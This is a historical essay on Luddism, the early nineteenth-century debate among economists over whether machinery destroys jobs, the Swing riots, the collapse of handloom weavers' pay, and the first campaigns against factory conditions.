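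Byron was right about witnesses, since Coldham had already told ministers that his informants would stop helping if their evidence might hang a man. Randall thinks the Act failed as a means of prosecution, but that the fear of hanging, together with the extra troops, quietened the Midlands. The courts tried the Nottinghamshire prisoners that spring under the old law and transported five.

The Act applied to stocking frames, lace frames and other knitting-trade machines, as the title in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* shows, so it did not cover Yorkshire's shearing frames. By early April 1812 the croppers there had frightened most small workshops out of using them, but the big mills were fortified. William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fought off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds on 12 April, and two attackers died of their wounds. Later that month gunmen killed another mill owner, William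 Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York, fourteen of them in one day. According to Smith, their crimes were an attack on a mill and Horsfall's murder.

In Lancashire, defenders of a mill at Middleton fatally wounded five rioters in April 1812, but its owners stopped using their power looms, reportedly because insurers would not cover the losses. Four days after the Middleton attack, a crowd burned a mill at Westhoughton with some 170 steam looms, but the weavers won no general concession.

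### Cobbett changes his mind

William Cobbett, the best-known radical journalist in England, wrote in his "Letter to the Luddites" of November 1816 that he was "quite sure" there could be no solid opposition to machinery. He reasoned that an employer who saved wages in one trade would spend them on wages in another, so total output would grow and displaced workers would find work. Economists later called this argument compensation theory.

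Ten years later Cobbett rode through the valley of the Avon in Wiltshire, where women and girls had once carded and spun wool for broadcloth, and found that work "wholly gone". In a passage reprinted in *William Cobbett on the decline of the Old Woollen Towns, 1826*, he wrote that the principles of his letter were correct enough "but their application cannot be universal". He now thought a machine that made a coat with less labour was a good thing only if the people who lost the work also shared in the profit. Here the machines and the profits were in Warminster, Trowbridge and other towns, while the valley had idle women and girls to support. He still held to his reasoning of 1816, but had noticed that it left out where the new spending went. Schneider has since traced the same loss of work through the parish returns.

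### What historians think the Luddites wanted

Hobsbawm's phrase "collective bargaining by riot" describes events at Arnold well. The knitters held machine parts to ransom and destroyed the employers' property when the employers refused their terms. The phrase fits the north less well. Randall thinks the Victorians invented the picture of Luddites as blind enemies of technology, but he describes the Yorkshire conflict as "much more directly that of man versus machine". A letter to a Stockport manufacturer threatened to destroy dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners".

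Historians also disagree about how political the Luddites were. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), saw a movement close to insurrection, provoked by a state that was abandoning its old duty to protect workers. Malcolm Thomis replied in 1970 that the Luddites were simply people who broke machinery as a calculated policy, with no real link to revolutionaries. John Dinwiddy later found that trade and politics mixed in the north during the later stages, but found no evidence of this in the Midlands. Randall thinks that industrial, radical and revolutionary aims were all present, in proportions that varied by place and month. Randall's account is the most convincing because it explains why Thompson and Thomis could each find so much supporting evidence.

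Binfield's *Luddites and Luddism* and a fuller printed edition made the Luddites' own words easier to study in 2004 by collecting about two hundred letters, songs and declarations. Binfield found that Midland writers appealed to the charter and to custom, Yorkshire writers made threats, and Lancashire writers borrowed from petitions, political economy and French revolutionary talk. He thought Lancashire differed because its cotton workers were too new to have customs to appeal to. Randall rejects this explanation because the weavers had run a county-wide strike in 1808.

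Katrina Navickas showed that northern Luddism was rural as well as urban, and Roberts has since made the same case for Nottinghamshire. Only 16 of the county's 123 episodes of frame-breaking took place in Nottingham itself. Village Luddites also burned haystacks, robbed houses and fired shots, and Roberts thinks historians from Thompson to Binfield have portrayed them as too orderly. He points out that 2,629 people in Nottingham signed Henson's petition, but only 2,078 did in the rest of the county, where most of the frames were. If he is right, many of the frame-breakers may have cared less about the charter and the buyer than the written declarations suggest.

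Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who calls himself a Luddite, popularized the story in *Blood in the Machine* (2023). He told NPR that the Luddites opposed "technology being used to exploit people" and hated how employers used the machinery more than the machinery itself. This is true of the wide frame but harder to square with the power loom, which the weavers wanted gone whoever owned it. In *Le passé d'une désillusion*, Bourdeau et al. (2006) had already observed that Thompson's successors were either scholars who were no longer militant or militants whose scholarship was less convincing.

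### Which predictions came true

The cotton weavers said that the power loom would end their trade, and it did. DJangi (2025), in *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, puts the number of British handloom weavers at 250,000 around 1800 and 7,000 sixty years later. The weavers were right about the cause and the scale, though the collapse took decades, and most of the men who attacked the mills in 1812 faced years of shrinking pay before it was complete. The croppers were also right, as the shearing frame did away with their craft.

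The stocking knitters were less accurate. Cut-ups did not drive out the full-wrought stocking. Felkin's figures from 1833 show hosiers still handling both, and large hosiery factories came only after the middle of the century. The knitters also blamed low pay on too many frames, too many workers and bad trade, so nobody can say how much of the low pay was due to the wide frame.

Lauderdale had also made a prediction, telling the Lords that the people in a mechanised trade would soon be better off. Cotton mills did go on to employ a great many people, so he had a case for the industry as a whole. But he was wrong about the croppers and handloom weavers, whose warnings had been about themselves.

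Violence could also bring about the harm the Luddites feared. In June 1816 they attacked John Heathcoat's lace factory at Loughborough after hearing a rumour that he meant to move production to Devon. According to *The Pentrich Rising*, the attack pushed him into moving to Tiverton in Devon and left the Loughborough knitters even more desperate.

### How the name became an insult

*The Times* was writing about "Luddites" by 30 January 1812, and a Hull newspaper had "Luddism" by September. *Luddite* (2025), a history of the word, finds that for more than a century people used it, rather rarely, for the machine-breakers themselves. The general sense appears in 1947, when a Houston columnist wrote of a "Luddite attitude" towards atomic energy. Use of the word then rose about 300-fold between 1960 and 2000, by Google's imperfect count of printed books. The Oxford English Dictionary dates the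 catch-all sense later still, to 1970, according to BBC's *Are you a Luddite?*

Merchant thinks the abuse began at once, when prosecutors presented the Luddites as misguided vandals. *Who Makes the Luddites Rise?*, a paper given at a history of science conference in July 2026, concentrates on the years from 1870 to 1901. By then the Luddites were in popular histories, dictionaries and encyclopedias, and newspapers and speakers kept repeating an old satirical line, "Who makes the quartern loaf and Luddites rise?" The paper argues that late Victorians treated new resistance to science and technology as a return of the machine-breakers, and that journalists and officials carried the word across the Empire and used it to classify and contain dissent. If so, people were using the comparison against opponents some fifty years before the earliest printed examples that historians have found of the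 word's general sense.

People can be called Luddites for reasons that have little to do with machines. In the 1980s, opponents of the miners' leader Arthur Scargill called him a "pithead Luddite", although he was fighting pit closures and had no particular quarrel with technology. The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?* recalls that in 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking was nominated for a satirical "Luddite Award" because he had warned about AI. In 2026 David Friedberg, an investor who advises the White House, called the fear that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day".

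Calling someone a "Luddite" works as a reply because it shifts the argument from the claim to the person making it. It groups the speaker with people who are thought to have hated all machines and are known to have lost. As Merchant told NPR, "Nobody wants to be associated with a loser." But the Luddites lost to soldiers, spies and hangmen, so their defeat doesn't show whether they were right about looms.

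The word "Luddite" would be fairer as shorthand for an argument from experience, that people have warned of this before and work as a whole did not run out. That argument deserves an answer, but it concerns the whole economy over several generations. The croppers and weavers made a narrower claim, that a particular machine would take a particular trade from the people in it, and they are a poor example of people who got that wrong. Friedberg also claimed that events are disproving the fear. Anyone can check that against employment figures, and calling the idea Luddite doesn't help them do so.

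## 1817 to 1848: economists argue over machinery and work

In 1812 the Earl of Lauderdale told the Lords, as a certainty, that better machinery soon raised the demand for labour. Over the next ten years economists tried to prove it. The most admired of them in Britain, David Ricardo, a wealthy former stockbroker who entered Parliament in 1819, first defended the claim and then decided it was wrong. The dispute became known as the machinery question and lasted until about 1848. In those years farm labourers smashed threshing machines across southern England and cotton weavers lost most of their pay.

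### How displaced workers were supposed to find work

Cobbett had given the Luddites a short version of compensation theory in 1816. J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist who wrote for the *Edinburgh Review*, gave the fullest early statement of it. Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, traces that statement to an article McCulloch published in 1821. Karl Marx later named the theory.

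McCulloch argued from the effect of machinery on prices. Suppose an invention lets a tenth of the workers make as much cotton cloth as the whole trade made before. Employers compete, so the price falls by nine-tenths. People then buy far more cloth, and the trade needs more than a tenth of its workers to make it. If customers go on spending the same total on cotton, they buy ten times as much and everyone keeps a job.

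McCulloch was sure that customers who spent less on cotton would not let the leftover money "lie idle" but would buy something else with it. The makers of those other goods would need more workers, and the displaced cotton workers could in time move to those jobs. He thought that people's wants, except for food and a few other things, had no limit, so they would always find a use for the money. He added that some of it would be saved and become new capital, and that building the machines also took workers.

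Ricardo had once reached the same conclusion by considering what happened to the employer's capital rather than the customer's money, but he withdrew it in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had reasoned that if machines quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners, wanting a profit on it, would use it to hire the same amount of labour to make something else.

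### Barton, and a change of sides

In *Observations on the circumstances which influence the condition of the labouring classes* (1817), John Barton questioned whether a growing capital always hired more labour. Economists of the time divided capital into fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, and circulating capital, mostly the food and wages that supported workers. An employer who moves money from wages into a machine is as rich as before but has less to pay workers with. Barton put his case to Ricardo, who replied on 20 May 1817 that no new machine "entirely supersedes" human labour. In 1819 Ricardo was still telling the Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour.

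Reviewing Barton's pamphlet with two other works in 1820, McCulloch wrote that adding to fixed capital lowered wages at first, though it would eventually raise them. Ricardo wrote to him to disagree, arguing that if one man's steam engine lowered wages, labour would become so cheap that no other employer would want an engine. McCulloch accepted the argument and published his full compensation theory the following spring, by which time Ricardo had come to believe that machinery could harm workers.

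The earliest evidence that Ricardo had changed his mind about machinery is a letter of 12 March 1821 from Thomas Malthus, the economist known for his work on population, to the Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi. Malthus wrote that Ricardo would now say machinery might "permanently injure the labourer". Malthus thought this went perhaps a little further than he would go himself. On 25 April Ricardo told McCulloch that McCulloch's article was very good but did not quite fit Ricardo's current opinions. Ricardo believed he had already mentioned the change, but he had not.

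### The £20,000 farmer

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who farms and makes other necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to support his workers for a year. He pays them £13,000 in wages and sells them £13,000 worth of food and necessities. By the end of the year they have produced £15,000 worth of these goods, and he keeps the extra £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital.

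One year he sets half his men to building a machine and leaves the other half producing food. He pays the same wages as before, so nobody is worse off yet. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and food worth £7,500. With his old buildings and tools that makes £22,000, and after consuming his usual £2,000 he still has a capital of £20,000. But the £2,000 has come out of the food, so only £5,500 is left to support workers the next year.

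| | Before | Building year | With the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capital in use | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Support for workers | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The farmer can now employ about 42 per cent of the labour he employed before. Ricardo called the whole output the gross produce and the part left for profits and rents the net produce. Workers live on the gross produce, but the employer cares about the net. Ricardo asked why an employer who still made his £2,000 should care whether the gross produce was £3,000, £10,000 or £15,000. He wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that the two always rose together.

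The damage happens in the year the machine is built, because half the men work on it instead of producing food to support them all the following year. Food then runs short, and low prices cannot help people who have no wages.

### What the example assumes

Ricardo did not state many of the assumptions his example needs. In *Ricardo on Machinery* (2016), Freni and Salvadori rebuilt the example with modern production theory to find which assumptions would reproduce his exact figures. In their version, the economy does not grow, because the capitalist consumes all his profit. Buildings and tools never wear out, and the rate of profit stays at 10 per cent.

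The farmer's motive is also puzzling, since building a machine leaves the same £2,000. Freni and Salvadori explain it by supposing that the machine suits only one of the better grades of land. The farmer expects an extra profit there, but once the machine is in use the landlord takes the gain as rent. The worst land in cultivation, which sets the rate of profit, is farmed as before.

Landlords who receive higher rents spend them, and that creates work. In the reconstruction, if landlords buy only goods made by hand labour, total employment recovers when their rents rise by £8,250 from an initial £1,100. Ricardo made the general point that labourers do better when the rich spend money on servants than when they spend it on carriages and furniture.

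Ricardo thought the same reasoning would hold for a cloth manufacturer. Freni and Salvadori find that much harder to support, because cheaper cloth for workers would change the rate of profit unless the new method was hardly more profitable than the old. They add that the strong assumptions serve to isolate the problem and do not show that it is rare. The assumptions do not show that it is common either. Ricardo's proof is enough to refute the claim that machinery can never reduce the demand for labour.

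### McCulloch's protest

McCulloch was plainly upset when he wrote to Ricardo from Edinburgh on 5 June 1821. Much of his letter was about how the change of view would look. He thought Ricardo could have dropped his old view quietly, but had instead made a "formal recantation" that gave better grounds to people who called political economy "a thing of fudge". He expected everyone who raised "a yell against the extension of machinery" to quote Ricardo's authority. McCulloch wrote that if the argument was sound, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book".

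McCulloch also objected to Ricardo's argument itself. He argued that employers install machines only to make goods more cheaply, and that cheaper goods benefit every class. No sensible man, he said, would sink his fortune in an engine he could not resell just to earn the profit he already had. He added that an iron plough does not do less work than a wooden one. In his *Principles*, he later wrote that in the real world machines "never lessen, but always augment gross produce".

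Ricardo replied on 18 June that a machine benefits buyers as buyers, but that it may also reduce the number of people able to buy. His second example was a cloth manufacturer who makes 10,000 yards worth £2 each, pays 9,000 yards' worth in wages and keeps 1,000 yards, worth £2,000. With a machine he makes only 3,000 yards and the price falls to £1 10s, but he keeps 1,500 yards, worth £2,250. His profit rises while output falls by more than two-thirds, and the people who would have bought the rest of the cloth were living on wages that he no longer pays.

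McCulloch did not believe that anyone could sell so much less cloth without its price rising. Ricardo had supposed that farmers who could no longer get cloth from the clothier would put their capital into making it. McCulloch answered that men do not change employments as easily as they walk from one room to another. That was a fair objection, but it counts at least as heavily against compensation theory, which depends on displaced weavers moving into other trades.

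McCulloch was right about output in cotton, the industry they both had in mind. Britain's raw cotton imports rose from 26 million pounds in a typical year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s. Any hardship among cotton workers therefore did not come from a fall in cloth production.

### What Ricardo did not conclude

Ricardo did not want anyone to stop or slow the machines. He said he had imagined a sudden invention for clarity, but real inventions came gradually and mostly absorbed new savings instead of draining the funds that already paid wages. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more. He expected the new savings to soon exceed what the workers had lost, making the demand for labour as great as before.

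Ricardo also thought that a country that discouraged machines would lose its capital to countries that did not. A machine at home still needs people to build and work it, but capital sent abroad employs nobody at home. The country would also have to trade goods that took it two days' labour to make for foreign goods that took one. Manchester's manufacturers had used much the same argument against the spinners in 1780. Moroizumi, cited by Ishii, thinks Ricardo wrote the chapter largely to oppose a plan by the mill owner and reformer Robert Owen to restrict machinery.

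Even so, Ricardo did not fully return to his old opinion. He thought that as capital grew, a larger share of it would go into machines, so the demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital. He also wrote that the labourers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Nine years earlier the Lord Chancellor had called it a mistaken notion. Ricardo agreed with the warning but rejected the remedy, and his chapter has no proposal for helping the people thrown out of work.

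Historians disagree about why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, doubt that Barton persuaded him, since Ricardo had considered and rejected Barton's argument in 1817. They think he was responding to events. He sat on a select committee on the Poor Laws from 1819, weavers were protesting about their pay, and in August of that year soldiers and yeomanry broke up a huge reform meeting at Manchester in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they acknowledge that nobody has found the moment of conversion. Ricardo's chapter doesn't mention weavers. When he explained himself to McCulloch, he compared his new opinion to a truth of geometry and was astonished to have missed it for so long. That makes it seem more likely that he changed his mind because he found a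 flaw in an argument than because of the weavers' protests.

### The wider quarrel

Ricardo's case was a small part of the controversy. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth stress how narrow his claim was, following the historian Maxine Berg, who wrote the standard book on the machinery question in 1980. His claim depended on the idea that employers pay wages out of a fixed fund, so that money spent on a machine must come out of wages.

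Many economists before and after Ricardo allowed for some short-run harm. Sir James Steuart wrote in 1767 that machines would put people out of work only if they arrived very suddenly, and then only for a time. Malthus and Sismondi instead feared a general glut, in which production outruns what people can buy. McCulloch at first grouped Ricardo with them, and had to apologise, because Ricardo feared too little output while Malthus feared too much. John Stuart Mill, in his *Principles* of 1848, doubted that improvements in production often hurt the labouring classes as a whole, even temporarily. Marx thought unemployment from machines was a serious evil under capitalism, but he also expected technology to lead to general prosperity after a revolution.

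Mokyr and colleagues use Berg to argue that fear of unemployment was not the workers' main objection. Working-class leaders complained about long hours and factory discipline, and people who protest about overwork are unlikely to lack work. But the workers with too much work and those with too little were often different people. A mill hand could be working too many hours in the same town and year that a handloom weaver was earning too little.

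### Captain Swing

Farm labourers staged the most violent protest of the period. It began in Kent in August 1830 and spread over 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking, robbery and assault. Threatening letters bore the name of a fictitious "Captain Swing". The rioters destroyed machines, and they also wanted higher wages and changes to the way parishes topped up their pay.

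Threshing machines took winter work from farm labourers, who had always beaten the grain out of the husks by hand with a flail. Hand threshing could bring in up to half of their winter income. A landowner near Canterbury reckoned that the barns in his parish, which had no machines, kept at least fifteen men threshing until May. The Scottish millwright Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and better and cheaper versions spread after 1810. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and women and boys could help run it.

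Historians had long argued about how much threshing machines contributed to the riots of 1830, since that year also brought a poor harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium. Mokyr and colleagues argued that the riots were aimed at cheap Irish labour as much as at machines. To estimate the machines' effect, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, from 1800 to July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, which either offered a farm with a machine or listed a maker's customers. They added machines that appeared in official surveys of farming, then matched the combined data to riot records for 9,674 parishes.

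The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine. That difference alone does not show that machines caused riots, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, and some other factor may have made both machines and riots more likely.

Caprettini and Voth therefore needed something that influenced where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with rioting, and they chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which in Britain grew better on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Soil had made no difference to unrest before the machines spread. It was also unrelated to poor relief, population density or the share of land under cereals, so it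 probably affected rioting only through the machines.

The size of the effect is less certain. A simple comparison that controls for other differences between parishes gives roughly 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine, when the average parish had 0.31 riots. The estimate based on soil is 6.4 to 6.6. Caprettini and Voth explain the gap partly by the poor coverage of the advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had any advertisement for one. This undercounting also inflates the soil-based estimate, because it attributes the riots to the few machines that were advertised. If advertisements missed machines at the same rate everywhere, the true effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

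In parishes closer than average to one of fifteen manufacturing centres, where people could leave for work in town, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in more distant parishes. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed much of the common land and labourers had lost the grazing that once helped them through a bad winter. Caprettini and Voth present both findings as suggestive, because soil was too weak a predictor of machine use within these smaller groups of parishes.

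Aidt and Leon, in *Structural factors or contagion*, studied how the riots spread over forty weeks in more than 10,000 English parishes. An unexpected riot in an average parish led to another 2.65 riots as unrest spread to its neighbours and then to theirs. Riots were more common in low-wage corn country, and in parishes with more traders and craftsmen, who could organise people. Enclosure by itself had no effect, which is consistent with Caprettini and Voth's finding that it made the effect of machines worse. But contagion complicates Caprettini and Voth's count, since a machine in one village could lead to a burnt barn in the next, where nobody owned a machine.

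Soldiers and the courts put the rising down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Mokyr and colleagues nevertheless count Swing among the few cases in which protest slowed mechanisation. The labourers were right about winter work. In 1834 unemployment rose more between summer and winter in places that had machines than in places without them, though the machines made no difference to summer unemployment.

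### What happened to the weavers

The handloom weavers' decline was slower and much larger. According to figures that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910, which Acemoglu and Johnson use, a weaver at home earned about 20 shillings a week in 1806, roughly twice a factory worker's wage. By 1820 this had fallen to 8s 3d, less than the factory wage, and by 1830 to 6s 3d. Because prices also changed, a parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much basic food a week's earnings bought. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

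Weavers gave much of this evidence while petitioning for help, so they had a reason to exaggerate their hardship. Wages also varied by town and by cloth, and many weavers worked longer hours as rates fell. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

Acemoglu and Johnson hold the power loom mainly responsible for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but the dates fit the later fall better than the earlier one. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and factories employed 11,000 weavers while 240,000 worked at home. Handloom weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806, so overcrowding must explain a good part of the early collapse. The power loom matters much more after 1820. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen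 times as much as a man at home, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

Wood's figures also put the peak of the trade later than the popular account does. The number of handloom weavers rose from 164,000 in 1801 to about 240,000 from 1820 to 1831, then fell to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. So for ten years or more, people stayed in a trade that already paid too little to live on.

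The historian David Landes attributed this to the men's obstinate refusal to give up their independence for a factory. That is part of it, but the economists Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the men had little other work to turn to. Most lived in Lancashire, the mills were not expanding fast enough to take them until the 1820s, and mill owners preferred women and children. Factory pay also barely rose, from 121 pence a week in 1806 to 124 in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson accept the older view that weaving had absorbed the hand-spinners a generation before, but Schneider's parish returns show that this was not true for many women outside Lancashire.

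### Engels' pause

Wages across the economy also stagnated for a long time while output grew. The economic historian Robert Allen named this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial Manchester in the 1840s. Acemoglu and Johnson review the dispute over how long it lasted.

Historians largely agree on how much money people earned but disagree about prices, and so about real wages, meaning what those earnings would buy. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein then rebuilt the price index and found a rise of only about 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Gregory Clark later estimated a gain of 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, compared with 21 per cent in Feinstein's series and 25 per cent in Allen's.

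Some of the difference came from their assumptions about bread. Feinstein assumed that working families spent around 30 per cent of their money on bread and flour, while Clark at first assumed 18.5 per cent. Allen objected to Clark's use of a 1734 figure from Jacob Vanderlint, a pamphleteer with a political case to make. Clark has since raised the share, but he and Allen still disagree over the prices of some foods, especially bread.

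By Clark's figures, the pause in real wage growth was over in the 1810s. By Feinstein's and Allen's, it lasted until the later 1820s or the 1830s, and Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Allen. They all agree that real wages rose steadily from the second half of the 1830s. Even the shortest estimate of the pause covers the years in which Ricardo was writing.

Machinery was only one influence on wages. Britain was at war for most of the period up to 1815, harvests were often bad and the population was growing faster than ever before. The flat national wage shows that most workers were not receiving the gains from machinery that McCulloch had promised them, but it does not show that machines were keeping wages down.

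### Scoring the short run and the long run

Mokyr and colleagues argue that the predictions of mass unemployment were mostly wrong. Early machines could replace only some kinds of human work, and they created a need for mechanics, mill overseers and clerks. Above all, new inventions created whole industries that the economists of the time failed to foresee, such as telegraphy, where the children of weavers could later find work.

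Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this happened in the end but say it was not automatic. In their account, wages depend on what one more worker is worth to an employer, and a machine that only replaces people can reduce that value even while it raises output per worker. Pay rises when the new technology also gives people new tasks, as the railways did, and when workers can bargain for a share. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law restricted unions for much of the period. They date the change to after about 1850.

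The two accounts differ less about the facts than about how much it matters that pay took so long to catch up with productivity. Mokyr and colleagues describe the weavers' decline as confined to one generation, and warn against making light of it. They accept that, by many estimates, pay took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up.

The warnings hold up well over the working lives of the people concerned. Handloom weavers and threshers lost what they said they would lose. McCulloch's claim that displaced workers would soon be as much in demand as ever was wrong for the weavers. Ricardo's view of the workers' interests was nearer the truth, but the fall in gross produce in his example cannot explain what happened in Lancashire, because cotton output rose steeply.

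Over fifty years or more, the optimists' forecasts held up better than the pessimists'. Neither permanent mass unemployment nor Sismondi's lasting glut came, and McCulloch was right that cheap goods and new spending would eventually support far more workers than the old trades had. Ricardo was also right that savings would restore the demand for labour in the long run, though not "soon", as he had said. By the late nineteenth century, as Berg found, economists outside the Marxist tradition had largely stopped discussing the machinery question. Living standards were clearly rising by then. But a weaver who was twenty in 1806, when the trade still paid 20 shillings a week, was about fifty when real wages began their steady rise, and his trade never recovered.

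## 1815 to 1855: critics of the factory and the campaign for shorter hours

While economists argued over whether machines would leave people without work, other critics worried about those who worked in the mills. Many were children, who might start at seven or eight years old and work from six in the morning until eight at night, with an hour off for dinner. Between 1815 and 1831 a mill owner, a poet, an essayist and a surgeon each published a warning about the new manufacturing system, and readers responded very differently to each.

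### A mill owner asks for a law

Robert Owen ran and part-owned a large cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland. He schooled his workers' children, still made money, and attracted thousands of visitors over ten years, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. In *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System* (1815), he warned that competition was driving workers "to a point of real oppression". He blamed the system more than the employers, who had grown up in it. Unless Parliament acted, he expected workers to acquire "a gross ferocity of character" that would endanger the whole country. He also thought British exports had probably peaked.

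Owen wanted to limit the mill day to twelve hours, including an hour and a half for meals. He also wanted mills to employ no children under ten and to give those under twelve only half a day's work. He expected owners to object that their rent and interest would be spread over a smaller output. He answered that a general law would raise every owner's costs alike, so customers would pay the difference, and he doubted that costs would rise much. At New Lanark he had found it more profitable to start children at ten than earlier.

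Owen's standing as a successful employer got him a hearing, and Parliament passed an Act in 1819, but it was much weaker than he had asked for. It covered only cotton mills, barred children under nine, allowed those from nine to sixteen to work twelve hours a day, and created no inspectors. Owen had lost many respectable supporters in 1817 by publicly attacking religion. He was wrong about exports, which went on growing for about a century. His answer on costs was better than it looked in 1815, and the ten-hours campaigners later used much the same argument.

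### The poet and his reviewer

In 1829 Robert Southey, the Poet Laureate, published his *Colloquies*, a book of conversations between himself and the ghost of Sir Thomas More. He described factory work as servitude that ruined bodies and minds, and he thought the system concentrated wealth, with great capitalists eating small ones "like pikes in a fish-pond". He hoped foreign competition would shrink British manufacturing and restore the nation to health. As evidence, he compared the old stone cottages of a Lake District village, with their hollyhocks and beehives, to the manufacturers' new ones, which were "naked, and in a row".

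Thomas Babington Macaulay, a young Whig writer, reviewed the book in the *Edinburgh Review* of January 1830, under the title *Southey's Colloquies on Society*. He wrote that Southey's method was to stand on a hill, look at a cottage and a factory, "and to see which is the prettier". He answered that poor relief in the year to March 1825 had cost about twenty shillings a head in rural Sussex and four in industrial Lancashire, and that Manchester's yearly death rate had fallen from one person in 28 in the middle of the eighteenth century to one in 45 by the time he wrote.

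The poor-rate figures were good evidence that mill districts offered more work than farming counties, though they made the towns look slightly better than they were, because a parish could send destitute migrants back where they came from. The death rates were less reliable because clerks in fast-growing towns missed many burials. Historians have since calculated that life expectancy in the largest provincial towns fell in the 1830s, soon after Macaulay wrote. Bad housing was much of the reason. Even Nassau Senior, who strongly defended the mills, described Manchester streets without drains in *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), with whole families living in the corner of a cellar and one street where cholera had entered every house.

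Macaulay then imagined the Britain of 1930, and his picture of it can be checked against what happened. He wrote "We prophesy nothing" and said many people would think such a forecast insane, but he plainly meant readers to believe something like it.

| What Macaulay imagined for 1930 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million in Britain and Ireland together |
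| Better food, clothes and housing than in 1830 | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Machines on undiscovered principles in every house | Partly: about a third of British homes had electricity |
| No highways but railways, no travel but by steam | No: motor cars and buses were taking traffic from the trains |
| A national debt that looked trifling | The debt of 1830 equalled about a year's revenue, but the First World War had left one nearly ten times as large |
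| Crops to the top of Ben Nevis | No |

Macaulay was right, against Southey, about living standards over a century. For the twenty years after 1830, Southey's case is stronger than his weak argument from cottages suggests, at least on health in the towns and the slow spread of the new wealth to wages. Foreign competition broke Lancashire's export trade in the 1920s, as Southey had hoped, but it brought mass unemployment instead of the national health he expected. Macaulay had said that progress came from the people's own energy and that the state should keep out of trade, schooling and relief. But by 1930 the British state ran schools and paid pensions and unemployment benefit, so the improvement he foresaw came partly through the kind of government he had ridiculed.

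### An essayist and a surgeon

Thomas Carlyle's essay "Signs of the Times" had appeared in the same *Edinburgh Review* in June 1829. He called the period the Mechanical Age and complained that people had grown "mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand", meaning that they now expected societies, committees and constitutions to do what conscience and effort had done before. He accepted that machines had made the country richer, but thought they were widening the distance between rich and poor. His warning was a moral one, with no date and little that anyone could measure. He also mocked the fashion for religious and political prophecy, which made him harder to dismiss as one more prophet. Timothy Walker, an American lawyer, replied in 1831 that machines freed people from drudgery and gave them time to think.

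Charles Turner Thackrah, a surgeon in Leeds, published a book in 1831 that examined, one by one, how the town's trades affected health. Tailors bent their spines by sitting cross-legged all day in crowded rooms, and flax workers breathed dust that damaged their lungs. He suggested remedies where he could, such as better ventilation. He also compared the death rate in Leeds with that of a country district and estimated that at least 450 people a year died in Leeds because of manufacturing, crowding and the habits that went with them.

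Macaulay compared Manchester with its own past, whereas Thackrah compared a town with the countryside at the same date. Both comparisons could be correct, and Macaulay conceded that towns were still deadlier. Thackrah's total does not show how many deaths the mills caused, because it includes deaths from crowding and drink. But he also described the injuries found in particular trades, which employers could check and members of Parliament could use.

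### The ten-hours campaign

In October 1830 the *Leeds Mercury* printed "Yorkshire Slavery", a letter by Richard Oastler, steward of an estate near Huddersfield. Oastler wrote that children in the worsted mills of Bradford lived in a slavery worse than that of the colonies. They worked from six in the morning to seven at night with half an hour for food. Many of the paper's readers were campaigning against colonial slavery, and Oastler meant to embarrass them. His information came from John Wood, a Bradford mill owner who disliked what he and his competitors were doing.

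Mill workers had already formed short-time committees to ask for a ten-hour day. They knew that Parliament would not limit the hours of grown men, whom most members regarded as free to make their own bargains. But hardly any mill could run without workers under eighteen, so a ten-hour limit for the young would also shorten the day for adults. Some campaigners hoped the lost hours would create jobs for the unemployed. The campaign argued in public from children's health, but adults also had a strong interest in its success.

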